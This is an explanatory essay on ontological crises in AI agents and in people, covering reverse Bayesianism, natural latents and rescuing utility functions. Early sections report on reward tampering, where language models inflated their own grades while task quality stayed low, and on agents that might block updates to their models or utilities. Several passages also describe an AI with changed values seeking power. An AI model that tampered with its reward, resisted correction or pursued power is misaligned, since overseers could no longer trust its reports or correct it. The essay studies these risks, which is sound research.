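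Africa and Ting (2025) prove a narrower result in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, where "wireheading" means tampering with one's own reward signal. They assume that a tampering action is available in every state and always brings the maximum reward of 1, while honest actions bring at most $r_{\text{task}} < 1$ on average. Tampering now and acting optimally afterwards then beats any honest action by at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$, however much the agent discounts the future. The proof is complete, but its conclusion follows almost directly from its assumptions.

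They also trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, in a setting where a model could grade itself. When that grade was its reward, Llama's reward for summarising news articles rose to about 0.95 while the measured quality of its summaries stayed near 0.05. With an external grader, quality reached about 0.20. The reward explains only part of the inflation, since self-awarded grades for summaries exceeded measured quality by about 0.92 when they counted as reward and by about 0.55 when they did not. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got about three quarters of the answers right, so tampering did not always replace the task. The experiment shows that training can produce this behaviour when a model can tamper just by writing down a high number. It is weaker evidence about agents that would have to discover a delusion box themselves.

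### Utilities over a learned model

A utility function over histories can depend on the agent's actions as well as its observations. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, note that including actions in the goal can prevent self-delusion. The heating agent could get utility for a reading of 20 degrees only if it had never reprogrammed the box. That would leave the utility function's domain unchanged and remove the incentive to tamper, provided the designer knew which actions count as tampering. Ring and Orseau's set-up clearly separates these actions from others. In an ordinary room, however, carrying a lamp to the window may or may not be tampering, depending on where the thermometer hangs, and the agent needs a model of the room to tell the difference.

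Hibbard's proposal is to calculate utility from such a model. The agent first infers the most probable model from its history,

$$\lambda(h) = \arg\max_q P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q)$$

where the prior $\rho(q)$ favours short programs, as AIXI's does. The model has internal states, which can represent things the sensors do not show. Let $z$ be a possible history of those states. With $q = \lambda(h)$, the utility of $h$ is an average over them:

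$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\,u_q(h,z)$$

Suppose the only relevant internal state in the heating agent's model is whether the region really is at 20 degrees, and $u_q$ is 1 if it is and 0 if not. Then $u(h)$ is the agent's credence that the region is at 20 degrees. While it watches the thermometer and adjusts the heater, that credence might be 0.95. If it programs the box to show 20 degrees, its history includes the programming, so under the model the reading is no evidence of the region's temperature. The agent no longer knows when to adjust the heater, and its credence might drop to 0.6. An agent that valued the reading itself would expect a utility of 1 from programming the box, but this agent doesn't program it because it expects only 0.6 from doing so, compared with 0.95 from using the thermometer.

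Hibbard gives two examples. In one, a variable that the agent can observe directly takes a new random value every four steps, and the agent scores 1 each time it predicts the next value correctly. If it watches the variable, it is right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, so it averages 0.875, compared with 0.5 if it uses the box and can only guess. Hibbard acknowledges that two examples do not prove that a broad class of agents will avoid self-delusion. He also notes that in a deterministic world, an agent that had learned an accurate model would no longer need to observe. But such an agent would not gain from the box either, because a false reading would not change the state it cares about.

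### The translation problem returns

The designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned the model. Hibbard distinguishes three cases. If the designer knows the environment completely, as in chess, they can supply the model and define utilities on it directly. If the designer knows nothing about the environment, a model-based utility function is impossible. The physical world falls between these two cases. There the designer writes a specification, which can include text, pictures, sounds or tables of numbers, and the agent must match it to some structure in the model it learns. In Hibbard's example, utility is 1 when John Smith is healthy, so the agent must find both John Smith and his health in its model.

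Hibbard's method gives the agent more information than de Blanc's, which uses only the structure of two models and a list of old utilities. A photograph of John Smith might still help the agent identify him after a change of physics. But Hibbard does not explain how to match specifications to the learned model. He assumes that the utility function comes with algorithms for this, and he accepts that a specification may match nothing in the model, or several things. In that case the agent fails or keeps learning, which might produce a match. If a specification described warmth as the motion of classical atoms, the heating agent would again have a goal that refers to nothing in its model. Hibbard expects that designers can make valid assumptions about the physical world. That is plausible for people and buildings, but less so for things that a new theory is likely to redescribe.

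Matching can go wrong even when nothing disappears. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) considers an agent that is 90% confident that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. One predictive model may represent this belief as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that takes these pairs as input would encourage opposite behaviour under the two models, although nothing in the world had changed.

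An agent that foresees such a switch may have a reason to prevent it. According to the same paper, an agent that wants its future self to pursue its present objective may try to preserve its predictive model, unless every update to the model comes with a matching update to the reward function, which requires a translation. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard describes a similar conflict. A utility function calculated from an imperfect model only approximates what the designers meant, so it should be updated as the model improves. But the agent might conclude that deleting these updates would best serve its current approximation. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions* describes a design without this motive, in which the agent plans as if its current model would choose all its future actions. This agent would let its model change, but its reward function would still have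 to interpret the new model's states correctly.

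## What happens to beliefs and preferences when an agent discovers possibilities it had not conceived of?

A new model of the world often contains everything the old one did and something more. Someone who has only planned for rain and sun may realise that it could also snow. Her utilities for rain and sun still apply, so she doesn't need to translate them. But her credences in rain and sun already add up to 1, so she has to take some credence from them to give to snow. *Reverse Bayesianism* (2013), by the economists Karni and Vierø, proposes the best-known rule for doing this.

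### Keeping the ratios

Suppose she gives rain a credence of 0.6 and sun 0.4, then thinks of snow and gives it 0.1. Under the rule, rain must stay one and a half times as likely as sun, so she divides the remaining 0.9 in the old proportions:

$$P^+(\text{rain}) = 0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.54 \qquad P^+(\text{sun}) = 0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.36$$

In general, let $P$ be her credences before the discovery and $P^+$ her credences after it. For any two possibilities $A$ and $B$ on the old list that she thought had some chance of being true,

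$$\frac{P^+(A)}{P^+(B)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

The name "reverse Bayesianism" fits because ordinary Bayesian learning removes possibilities instead of adding them. If she later learned that it would not snow, she would rule out snow and divide 0.54 and 0.36 by 0.9, which gives 0.6 and 0.4 again.

The rule does not determine how likely the agent should think snow is. Credences of 0.3 for rain, 0.2 for sun and 0.5 for snow would also satisfy it. Karni and Vierø accept this, but reply that standard Bayesian theory similarly does not fix the credences an agent should start with.

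Adding snow is an expansion of her list, like the tenant's realisation that the landlord might sell. A refinement divides a possibility already on the list. If she realises that rain can be light or heavy, she might split her 0.6 for rain into 0.4 for light rain and 0.2 for heavy rain. Sun stays at 0.4 because she has added nothing from outside the old list.

In Karni and Vierø's model, a state specifies which consequence each available act would have, and this definition produces both kinds of growth. With two acts and two consequences there are four states. Adding a third consequence raises the number to nine, including the original four, so this is an expansion. Columbus, for example, could have foreseen drowning, turning back or reaching India, but not finding a new continent. Adding a third act instead raises the number from four to eight by splitting each old state in two, so this is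 a refinement. The nuclear chain reaction that Fermi produced in 1942 was a new act, since people already knew about electricity and explosions but not about this way of producing them.

### What the theory assumes about preferences

Karni and Vierø derive their rule from assumptions about the agent's preferences. One of these, invariant risk preferences, is that a discovery does not change how she ranks lotteries over outcomes she already knew about. If she preferred a dull, dry day for certain to a coin toss between a sunny picnic and a soaking, she still does after discovering that it could snow.

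Another assumption, for expansions, is that her preference between two options must stay the same if they have the same result as each other in every new state. Suppose one ticket pays a prize worth 2 units of utility if it rains, another pays a prize worth 3 if it is sunny, and both are otherwise worth nothing. At the start she is indifferent between them, because $0.6 \times 2 = 0.4 \times 3$. Neither ticket pays out if it snows, so she must still be indifferent after she thinks of snow. Then $P^+(\text{rain}) \times 2 = P^+(\text{sun}) \times 3$, so the ratio of the probability of rain to that of sun is still 3 to 2.

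An agent's utilities for known outcomes carry over unchanged, but they do not determine the utility of a new outcome, which can change her choice. Suppose a picnic is worth 1 in the sun and 0 in the rain, and a museum is worth 0.5 in any weather. At first she chooses the museum, because its expected utility is 0.5 and the picnic's is 0.4. She then discovers that it might snow, and her probabilities become 0.36 for sun and 0.1 for snow. If a picnic in the snow is worth 3 to her, the picnic's expected utility rises to $0.36 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 3 = 0.66$, and she chooses the picnic.

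The assumption about lotteries has some experimental support. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, reports that he and a colleague tested it in 2017 and could not reject it. But their subjects became aware only of extra outcomes in some lotteries. Schipper doubts that the ratio rule suits discoveries that transform how a person sees things.

### Discoveries that are also evidence

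Suppose you see your partner go into your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late. You give credence 0.8 to an affair and 0.2 to their being just friends. Someone then points out that they could be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which had not occurred to you. You might now give 0.5 to the party, 0.4 to an affair and 0.1 to a friendly visit for some other reason. Your total credence that they are just friends is now 0.6, so the ratio of affair to friendship has changed from 4:1 to 2:3. Steele and Stefánsson describe this case (without the numbers) in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* and see nothing irrational in the change.

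They also use special relativity as an example. Nineteenth-century physicists could ask whether the measured speed of light depends on how fast the observer is moving, but they had never considered Einstein's theory, which later changed physicists' relative confidence in the possible answers. This example is less clear than the party because physicists also had evidence for the theory and came to accept it.

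Refinement can have the same effect. In another of their examples, you are wondering what your local cinema is showing, and you think a thriller and a comedy equally likely. Then it occurs to you that the film, which will be in French or German, could use easy or difficult language. The owner is simple-minded, so you put easy language at 0.8. If you think a thriller has a 0.7 chance given easy language and a 0.2 chance given difficult language, your credence in a thriller becomes

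$$0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.60$$

and the ratio has moved from 1 to 1 to 3 to 2. A defender of the rule might object that you should have worked this out earlier from what you knew about the owner. Steele and Stefánsson answer that you couldn't have, because the idea of language difficulty was the missing link in the inference.

One could also defend the rule by saying that "they are having an affair" expresses a different proposition once you have thought of the party, so the rule never applied to it. Steele and Stefánsson consider this ad hoc. This defense would also make the rule empty, since a rule about old propositions applies to nothing if every discovery replaces them all.

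A more promising defence divides the change into two steps. The agent's awareness grows first, with the ratios fixed, and then she learns something in the ordinary way. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) gives a formal model of this, in which the agent extends her credences to the larger list and then conditions on what she has learned. The model works well when some event prompts the discovery. If our picnicker thinks of snow because she sees a lorry gritting the road, the lorry is evidence about the weather. It is harder to say what the second step would be if you thought of the surprise party unprompted, while washing up. Steele and Stefánsson reject the two-step account because the second step in such a case would be a spontaneous change with nothing to explain it.

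They also consider a weaker rule, which says that if an agent assumes the old list was complete, her credences should equal her old ones. The party example obeys this rule, because if she sets the party aside, the remaining 0.4 and 0.1 are still in the ratio 4 to 1. In a refinement, however, the old list was complete but too coarse, so the weaker rule would leave every old credence unchanged, and the cinema example breaks it. Steele and Stefánsson conclude that the original rule holds only when the discovery is irrelevant to the comparison between the two old possibilities. That seems right, but the agent then has to judge relevance before she can use the rule, and she cannot do that from her old credences alone.

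### The shower and the coin

Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, describes two cases in which you start with the same credences but should end with different ones. In the first, you are staying with Bob, who rents a room from a landlord living in the same flat. You hear singing from the shower and think it equally likely to be Bob or the landlord. Then you realise that the flat could have another tenant. In the second, someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin. You think that the tails side always shows a lion, then learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. In the table, you give the new possibility a credence of 0.2 in each case.

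| Shower | Before | After | Coin | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The landlord | 0.5 | 0.4 | Heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bob | 0.5 | 0.4 | Lion | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Another tenant | – | 0.2 | Stonehenge | – | 0.2 |
| Some tenant | 0.5 | 0.6 | Tails | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the ratio rule applies to every pair of old propositions, the agent can give no credence to the possibility of another tenant, because "Bob" and "some tenant" started with equal credence and would have to stay equal. In the shower case, it seems right to keep the ratio of the landlord to Bob. But keeping the ratio of heads to lion in the coin case would give 0.4 to heads and 0.6 to tails, and nobody should think a fair coin is more likely to land tails because of what is engraved on it. The logical relations and starting credences are the same in both cases, so Mahtani argues that no formal restriction on the rule could handle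 both.

Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, replies that awareness growth has two stages, because the agent must revise her list of possibilities before any rule can extend her credences to the new list. On this approach, the two cases differ at the first stage. The other tenant is an addition to the list, while Stonehenge splits tails in two, and the ratio rule gives the right answer in each case once that is clear. Schipper represents the relation between the lists as a projection from new states to old ones, the same direction as de Blanc's translation map. Lion and Stonehenge both project to tails. The agent cannot get this projection from her old credences, so she must get it from another source, such as what she knows about coins and flats.

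Mahtani thinks it comes from attitudes the agent already had. Suppose the singer shouts that he is a tenant too. On a first visit to what looks like shared accommodation, you would be mildly surprised. If Bob and the landlord were close friends whose small flat you knew well, you would be astonished. You had not consciously considered another tenant in either case, so the difference suggests that you already had some attitude to the possibility. If that attitude was a credence, ordinary Bayesian learning may be enough. An unfamiliar tone in the singing could make another tenant more likely, while seeing a Stonehenge coin would not make tails more likely. Mahtani offers no rule for cases where the agent thinks of a new possibility without receiving any evidence, and regards those cases as a problem for Bayesians generally.

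De Canson (2024) also defends the orthodox theory in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, arguing that all awareness growth is refinement. For example, the picnicker could start with probabilities of 0.54 for rain, 0.36 for sun and 0.1 for "some other weather". Thinking of snow would then only divide the last entry. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that an agent can make sense of such an entry when she can't say what it includes. This doubt seems stronger for physics than for weather, because people have a fair idea of what other weather is possible.

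### How much can rationality require?

An agent's credences may also shift without new evidence, because she would have started with different ones if she had known all the possibilities. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, imagines someone who knows nothing about her friend Jan's politics and assigns a credence of 1/3 each to liberal, centrist and conservative. She then learns that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals. She still knows nothing about Jan's politics, so she assigns 1/4 to each of the four positions, and her credence that Jan is a liberal rises to 1/2.

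This looks suspicious, because someone could make liberalism more probable by naming its factions. Pettigrew considers the objection that the two factions are subcategories and should split the one-third credence given to liberalism. He replies that a position's place in a political classification is little evidence of how many people hold it, and that its supporters may gain by having it counted as a main category. The example therefore depends on whether the original three positions deserved equal credences.

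Pettigrew then examines what the usual arguments for Bayesian learning imply when an agent's awareness grows. One argument compares plans for responding to evidence by their expected utility. An agent cannot compare plans for responding to a possibility she has not yet conceived of, because considering it would mean she had already discovered it. This argument therefore places no limit on how she responds to the discovery.

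According to another argument, her present credences must be a weighted average of the credences she might end up with. Suppose she thinks Jan is equally likely to be on the left or the right. She may plan to lower her credence that Jan is on the left to 5/12 if she learns that the left has two factions, and to raise it to 7/12 if she learns that the right has two. The average is still 1/2, so the plan is permissible, though odd. Pettigrew concludes that rationality constrains responses to new possibilities much less than responses to new evidence.

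Schipper finds that even a little doubt about the old credences can break the ratio rule. Suppose an agent is 90% confident that rain and sun are equally likely, and gives 10% to the view that rain is twice as likely. She acts on whichever view she finds most probable. She then realises that it might be windy and has to extend each view to cover wind. If the first view has ten possible extensions, each gets 9%. If the second has only one, it keeps its 10% and becomes the most probable, so she now treats rain as twice as likely as sun. This change depends on her acting on a single view. If she averaged the two, her credence in rain would be about 0.52 both before and after.

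An agent may also expect further surprises. In the first model in *Unintended Consequences* (2026), an agent can abandon one causal model after another and still be certain that her current list of causal models contains the true one. The paper then adds agents who know they may be missing something but don't know what it is. Karni and Vierø (2016) extended their earlier theory to an agent who anticipates discoveries and assigns utility to consequences she cannot yet imagine and that may not exist.

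### When the old possibilities do not survive

All these rules apply only if the old possibilities are still events in the enlarged space, either unchanged or as sets of finer possibilities. An agent that finds its corridor longer than expected can meet this condition once it decides what it meant by its old squares, and can then apply the ratio rule.

The theory can allow for a discovery that rules out some of the old states. In Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020), the ratios then hold only among the states that remain. The theory may even cover a change of physics, if the old and new physics can both describe the same acts and results. In Karni and Vierø's example, light from a fast-moving torch reaches its target at the usual speed of light. A Newtonian could imagine that result but gave it no credence, so in their model it is an old state that has become possible.

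The heating agent's old states were arrangements of classical atoms, and no event in its quantum model corresponds to any of them. Any credences would therefore satisfy the ratio rule, because there are no shared events to compare. Mahtani's unconscious attitudes may not help either, since she leaves aside cases that involve radically new concepts. The assumption about preferences also has no effect, because it covers only lotteries over outcomes on both lists. The outcome the agent valued, a particular pattern of atomic motion, is only on the old list, so the theory allows the agent to assign any utilities to the states of the quantum model.

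## Can values be defined so that they survive a change of ontology?

An agent that is free to assign any utilities to its new states could end up wanting almost anything. The danger depends on what its new values are. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, rated the possibilities in an informal typology, which the wiki page *Ontological crisis* dates to October 2011.

| The AI after the crisis | Danger | Armstrong's reason |
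|---|---|---|
| It can no longer make sense of the world | None | It can't do anything, but this is very unlikely, because its own observations and deductions led it to the new model |
| Its utilities are scrambled, and its actions cannot affect them | Low | It will most likely do nothing |
| Its utilities are scrambled, but its actions can affect them | Very high | It will seek power for alien ends, though people may notice the change |
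| It has its old values plus a lot of noise | Maximal | It is probably harmful, and people will find the change hard to notice |
| It has its old values plus a little noise | High | It is still probably harmful, though some built-in precautions may go on working |

Armstrong uses "noise" to mean changes that look random to people but make sense to the AI. A heating agent with noisy values might keep its region warm on most nights but freeze it whenever the air is humid. The "low" rating may be too generous, because an agent that cannot affect its utilities in the most likely worlds might act for the sake of unlikely worlds where it can affect them, as the imaginary diamond machine did.

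Armstrong asked what happens when methods like de Blanc's fail. Others have tried to make failure less likely by attaching utilities to something more durable than the basic states of a physical theory. Their proposals assume that the new model predicts well, so they don't help an AI that can't form such a model.

### Utilities of events

Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, attributes the problem to a view he calls reductive utility. On this view, a possible world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, and a utility function assigns a number to each configuration. If the agent cares about beauty or consciousness, the function has to include a detector that finds them among the particles. A detector defined for classical particles no longer works once the agent believes the world is made of something else.

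Demski starts instead from what the agent can think about. He uses the Jeffrey-Bolker theory, in which events, such as "the room is warm tonight", have both probabilities and utilities. The agent can combine events using "and", "or" and "not", but the events need not be sets of complete worlds. The theory assumes that any event can be divided further, so there is no bottom level for a new physics to replace. Tables and quarks have equal standing, since the agent infers both from experience.

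The utilities of events have to fit together. For any events $A$ and $B$,

$$U(A)P(A) = U(A \wedge B)P(A \wedge B) + U(A \wedge \neg B)P(A \wedge \neg B)$$

where $\wedge$ means "and" and $\neg$ means "not". In other words, an event's utility is the average of the utilities of its parts, weighted by their probabilities. Take the heating agent's choice of the high setting, which was worth 1 on a cold night and 0.8 on a mild one, with a 0.3 chance of cold. If the agent gives probability 0.5 to choosing that setting, whatever the weather, then

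$$U(\text{high}) \times 0.5 = 1 \times 0.15 + 0.8 \times 0.35 = 0.43$$

and $U(\text{high})$ is 0.86, the same as before. In the orthodox calculation, the agent had to know the values 1 and 0.8 to work out 0.86. In the Jeffrey-Bolker theory no utility comes first, so the agent could start with 0.86 and use it to check how it values the two parts.

This could help when the physics changes. Suppose the agent gives "the room is warm", $W$, a probability of 0.6 and a utility of 0.8. It then adopts quantum physics and can consider a new event, $Q$, that the energy of the room's contents lies in a certain range. It learns that the two events nearly always go together. The probability of both is 0.59, and the probability of each without the other is 0.01. The averaging condition gives

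$$0.8 \times 0.6 = U(W \wedge Q) \times 0.59 + U(W \wedge \neg Q) \times 0.01$$

If all utilities lie between 0 and 1, $U(W \wedge Q)$ must be between about 0.80 and 0.81. Applying the condition to $Q$ as well puts $U(Q)$ between 0.78 and 0.82. The agent now has a utility for an event in quantum physics without anyone having written a translation map. But if $Q$ had covered only half of the warm cases, $U(W \wedge Q)$ could have been anything from 0.6 to 1.

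The calculation needs an event that the agent can think about both before and after the change, and the probabilities that this event occurs together with each of the new ones. De Blanc's heating agent has no such event. Once it gives its favoured pattern of atomic motion a probability of zero, the averaging condition for that pattern becomes $0 = 0$ and restricts nothing. The condition also applies only at a single moment, so keeping $U(W)$ at 0.8 while the agent's theory of physics changes requires a separate assumption, much as Karni and Vierø had to assume that a discovery doesn't change preferences between known outcomes.

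If $U(W)$ stays fixed, the agent avoids the complete scrambling in Armstrong's table, because the utilities of all the particle arrangements that count as warm must still average 0.8. The individual utilities can still be noisy, though. If utilities are unbounded, the agent could divide the warm cases into two equally likely halves worth 100 and −98.4, and it would then care far more about which half it was in than about warmth.

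Demski also prefers events for a computational reason. Suppose an agent gets 10 units of utility if it ever presses a button, and −10 if it never does. No program can compute this utility from a day-by-day record of an endless history, because after any number of days without a press, the agent could still press the button the next day. An agent that works with events needs only a probability that it will ever press the button. If that probability is 0.9, its expected utility is $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 10 = 8$, which falls with each day that passes without a press.

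In a review posted below *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, a reader agreed that ontology is a real problem for utility functions but thought the Jeffrey-Bolker theory offered at best a hint of a solution. In the reviewer's view, a full solution would have to specify the language in which the agent forms events and how observations change the utilities of those events, then prove that such an agent behaves well. The reviewer also doubted that working with events makes difficult utilities computable in general. For example, if a randomly chosen computer program presses a button when it finishes running, the probability of a press is uncomputable.

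Demski's preferred version drops the utility function altogether. The agent instead keeps estimates of utility and revises them by logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to claims it has not had time to work out, including mathematical ones. Any revision is allowed as long as nobody can easily exploit the estimates with a Dutch book, a set of bets that the agent would accept one by one but that together guarantee a loss. The reviewer was not convinced that this fills the gap. The doubt seems fair, because an agent's estimates could be coherent both before and after a crisis in which warmth lost most of its value. The reviewer added that an agent can handle changes of ontology without giving up utility functions, and pointed to infra-Bayesian physicalism, which keeps them but calculates expectations from sets of probability distributions instead of single ones, and which has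 restrictions of its own.

### The pointers problem

An agent infers that a room is warm from a thermometer or from the feeling in its skin. The room's warmth is a latent variable, which means that the agent's model contains it but the agent can only infer it. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that most human values concern latent variables, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, because our eyes and ears give us only light and sound. Someone may hope that a friend who went missing ten years ago has had a happy life, though she may never learn whether he did. Merely believing it would not satisfy her.

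Hibbard's model-based agent also had utilities over inferred states. Wentworth asks what happens when a second agent, with a different model, tries to act on the first one's utilities. Suppose a person values the happiness of ghosts and asks an AI for help. If the AI plans with her model, its predictions may be wrong. If it uses a better model without ghosts, part of her utility function has no input. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem, because the latent variables in a person's model feel to that person like pointers to something real. Solving it would require specifying which things in the world, or in another model, correspond to those variables, and what that correspondence means.

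The AI cannot avoid the problem by asking for her opinion. If it shows her pictures of possible worlds, she will rank those with mass graves low, but she may not notice a mass killing that the pictures leave out. The AI could then conclude that she wants mass killings kept out of the news. If it asks her to rank its actions instead, she has to foresee their results, and some actions may not fit into her model. A premodern person, for example, could not have judged a plan for genetic engineering. Her choices also reveal little about how much she values the happiness of people they will never affect.

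Wentworth accepts that ghosts probably correspond to nothing in the world, but thinks many latent variables do correspond to something. For example, you can learn something about other trees by examining one. Even an alien with a radically different model could notice this pattern and use it for prediction, so "tree" is not just a feature of the human model.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, state conditions under which one agent can be certain that another agent's model contains its concept. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two sets of observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each uses a latent variable to explain why the two sets are related. Alice's latent, $\Lambda_A$, is natural if it meets two conditions. One, called mediation, is that the two sets are independent once the latent is known:

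$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda_A) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda_A)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda_A)$$

The other, called redundancy, is that she can work out the latent from either set alone:

$$\Lambda_A = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

Suppose someone flips a coin in two batches of 1,000. The coin's bias, its chance of landing heads, meets the mediation condition exactly, because if you know the bias is 0.7, seeing the first batch doesn't help you predict the second. Redundancy holds approximately, because you can estimate the bias to within about 0.03 from either batch alone. You would learn very little about the bias from a single flip, so Alice and Bob must treat the flips as two large batches rather than 2,000 separate observations. They also have to round the bias, since no amount of data determines all its decimal places, and rounding makes mediation slightly inexact.

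Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent, $\Lambda_A$, is natural, it is a function of Bob's latent, $\Lambda_B$, as long as Bob's also meets the mediation condition. The proof is short in the exact case. Once the value of $\Lambda_B$ is fixed, the two sets of observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too. But both equal $\Lambda_A$, so they always match. Two independent quantities can be certain to match only if neither varies, so fixing Bob's latent also fixes Alice's.

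In the coin example, Bob may never have thought about bias. He might explain the results by the coin's shape and weight distribution, or his latent might just be the number of heads in the first batch. Alice can calculate the bias from either one, as accurately as the data allow.

No weaker conditions would give Alice this guarantee. Bob could use all of $X_1$ as his latent, or all of $X_2$, because either choice makes the two sets independent. Alice's latent is sure to be a function of whichever he chooses only if she can work it out from each set alone, which is the redundancy condition.

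The theorem still holds approximately when its conditions hold approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure the error by entropy, which is the uncertainty about a variable in bits: 0 for a known fact and 1 for the toss of a fair coin. In their worked example, the variable is whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch. The second batch usually has the same majority. If every bias was equally likely beforehand, knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority, mostly because of coins that are nearly fair. By the theorem, knowing the bias leaves at most twice that, about 0.12 bits.

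A small error in bits can be a large error in value, because entropy depends on how probable the mismatched cases are but not on how much they matter. An AI that searches hard for high utility might steer towards those cases, which would produce the noisy values that Armstrong considered most dangerous.

Some related observations have no natural latent. Suppose two weather stations each report rain on half of all days but agree on three days out of four. Every combination of reports occurs, so the only quantity that can be determined with certainty from either report alone is a constant, which doesn't explain why the reports are related. Using the first station's report as the latent would satisfy mediation, but the second station's report would leave about 0.81 bits of uncertainty about it.

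Temperature is one of Wentworth and Lorell's main examples. When the gas in a container is at equilibrium, every fair-sized part of it has the same temperature, and the detailed states of separate parts are roughly independent once that temperature is known. A heating agent that valued temperature in this sense, rather than a pattern of atomic motion, should be able to find it again in a quantum model. But both models have to describe the same observations, and the detailed state of the gas can't be one of them, because it is a list of atomic positions and speeds in one model and a quantum state in the other. The readings of two thermometers at opposite ends of the room would be better observations to use. Even then, the air beside a working heater is warmer than the air by the window, so neither reading can be inferred from the other, and the room has no single temperature to translate between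 the models.

The theorem can't help Ada if her ancestors' moods affect nothing she can observe, because she can't work them out from any data. Suppose instead that she had taken good harvests and healthy children as signs that the ancestors were content, and then stopped believing in spirits. Her new model might contain a variable that explains both signs, such as the weather, and the theorem could connect "the ancestors are content" with it. But she might well say that good weather was never what she wanted. The theorem carries information about the observations from one model to another, but it doesn't establish that this information is what the agent valued.

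Wentworth and Lorell claim only that translation is possible in principle, and say that agents must still find out which words refer to which latents. They also give reasons to expect that different minds will often share concepts. Children learn words from a handful of examples, so they must have ruled out most possible meanings before they hear the word. For AI systems, they cite the successful merging of networks and 2024 work by Huh and colleagues, which suggests that different neural networks largely converge on similar internal representations. But merging often combines versions of one original model, so it is weaker evidence about systems trained separately. Similar representations also need not satisfy mediation and redundancy, and Wentworth and Lorell do not test whether the variables in any trained network do.

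### Rescuing the utility function

An engineer would readily switch to the quantum definition of temperature. Eliezer Yudkowsky generalized this response into a principle he called rescuing the utility function. According to Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, if something you value turns out to consist of something else, you should by default value that other thing in the same way.

Yudkowsky imagines a species that values warmth for its own sake and then learns that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Some of its members despair because there is "really" no heat. In his view, they have mixed a fact about physics with the value claim that only heat basic to physics could be worth having. Nobody had good reason to expect the lowest level of the universe to match the picture of it that people are born with.

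The principle requires a way to identify the new thing. In this example, particle motion qualifies because it does what heat did. Fast particles pass on their speed when they hit slow ones, just as heat flows from hot objects to cold ones. Similarly, heat melts ice, and fast enough molecules break the bonds that hold ice together. The species can recognise these matches because it still has words for ice and for hot and cold objects. The heating agent lacks this information, so its designers would have to record what temperature does, in terms that the new model also uses.

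This approach prevents the scrambling that Armstrong feared when a concept has one clear successor, since a warm summer is still better than a cold winter. It gives less guidance when a concept turns out to cover several things. Suppose the species had also counted the heat of chilli peppers as valuable warmth. The principle allows it to go on valuing both kinds, or to decide that it had never cared about the peppers in the same way.

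Looking for the closest match can also mislead. People once explained heat as a fluid called caloric, and someone might have built a moral theory on the goodness of caloric. The real thing most like that fluid might be electricity, but it would be odd to start valuing electricity instead. Yudkowsky suggests returning to the feeling about warmth that came before the theory and attaching it to particle motion. He contrasts this with a woman who believes in private property and then realises that everything she owns, including her body, is made of atoms that come and go. Her theory did not come from a factual mistake, so she can keep it and apply it to atoms.

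This distinction sometimes gives an unattractive answer. Yudkowsky notes that believing God created all souls equal seems to have helped turn people against slavery. Someone who stopped believing in God or souls, and gave up every moral view that had grown out of that belief, might also give up the conclusion that all people have rights. He leaves open how much of their moral theory a person should keep.

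The hardest objection for Yudkowsky is that giving up the value is just as consistent as rescuing it. One agent might value particle motion as its ancestors valued warmth, while another has erased every feeling it had about warmth. Neither wants to become like the other, so a desire for consistency does not help a confused person choose which to imitate. Yudkowsky accepts this, but replies that the confused person still has the old feelings and will probably find it unattractive to become an agent that values nothing. He presents this as an appeal to intuition, not a proof, and it leaves open whether any one reinterpretation is correct. The appeal may persuade a person who misses the warmth, but a machine whose utility function has just returned an error has no such feelings unless its designers gave it something that serves the same purpose.

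## What do people do when their world view changes, and is there a right way to do it?

Most people who learn that their bodies consist of particles go on wanting what they wanted before. In *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, Wei Dai suggests that they keep their everyday picture of the world and the values that apply to it, and use physics only to make predictions, without translating their values into its terms. A nurse who gives a patient morphine may use her knowledge of how the drug acts on nerve cells to choose the dose. But she wants the patient to stop hurting, and she never has to work out which movements of particles make up the pain.

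Wei Dai thinks this is rather clever, but he expects it to fail in a future where people have unusual kinds of minds, exist in huge numbers of copies, or merge into groups with no clear boundaries. In the everyday picture, one object carries the label "self", and a selfish person treats that object differently from the rest. The label is clear enough as long as exactly one person tomorrow will remember being her today.

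### Values that need a single self

Suppose a machine can copy a person, body and mind, and leave the original unharmed. Nora, who cares only about her own enjoyment, has three options. The numbers show how much enjoyment each resulting person would get.

| Option | Nora's original body | The copy | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No copying | 8 | – | 8 | 8 |
| Copying, with equal shares | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
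| Copying, with unequal shares | 9 | 0 | 9 | 4.5 |

If "my enjoyment" means the enjoyment of whoever has her original body, Nora should choose copying with unequal shares. If it means the total for everyone who remembers being her, she should choose equal shares, and if it means their average, she should refuse to be copied. Until now only one person has remembered being Nora, and she has had the original body, so the three readings have always been equivalent in practice and nothing Nora has wanted or done favours one of them.

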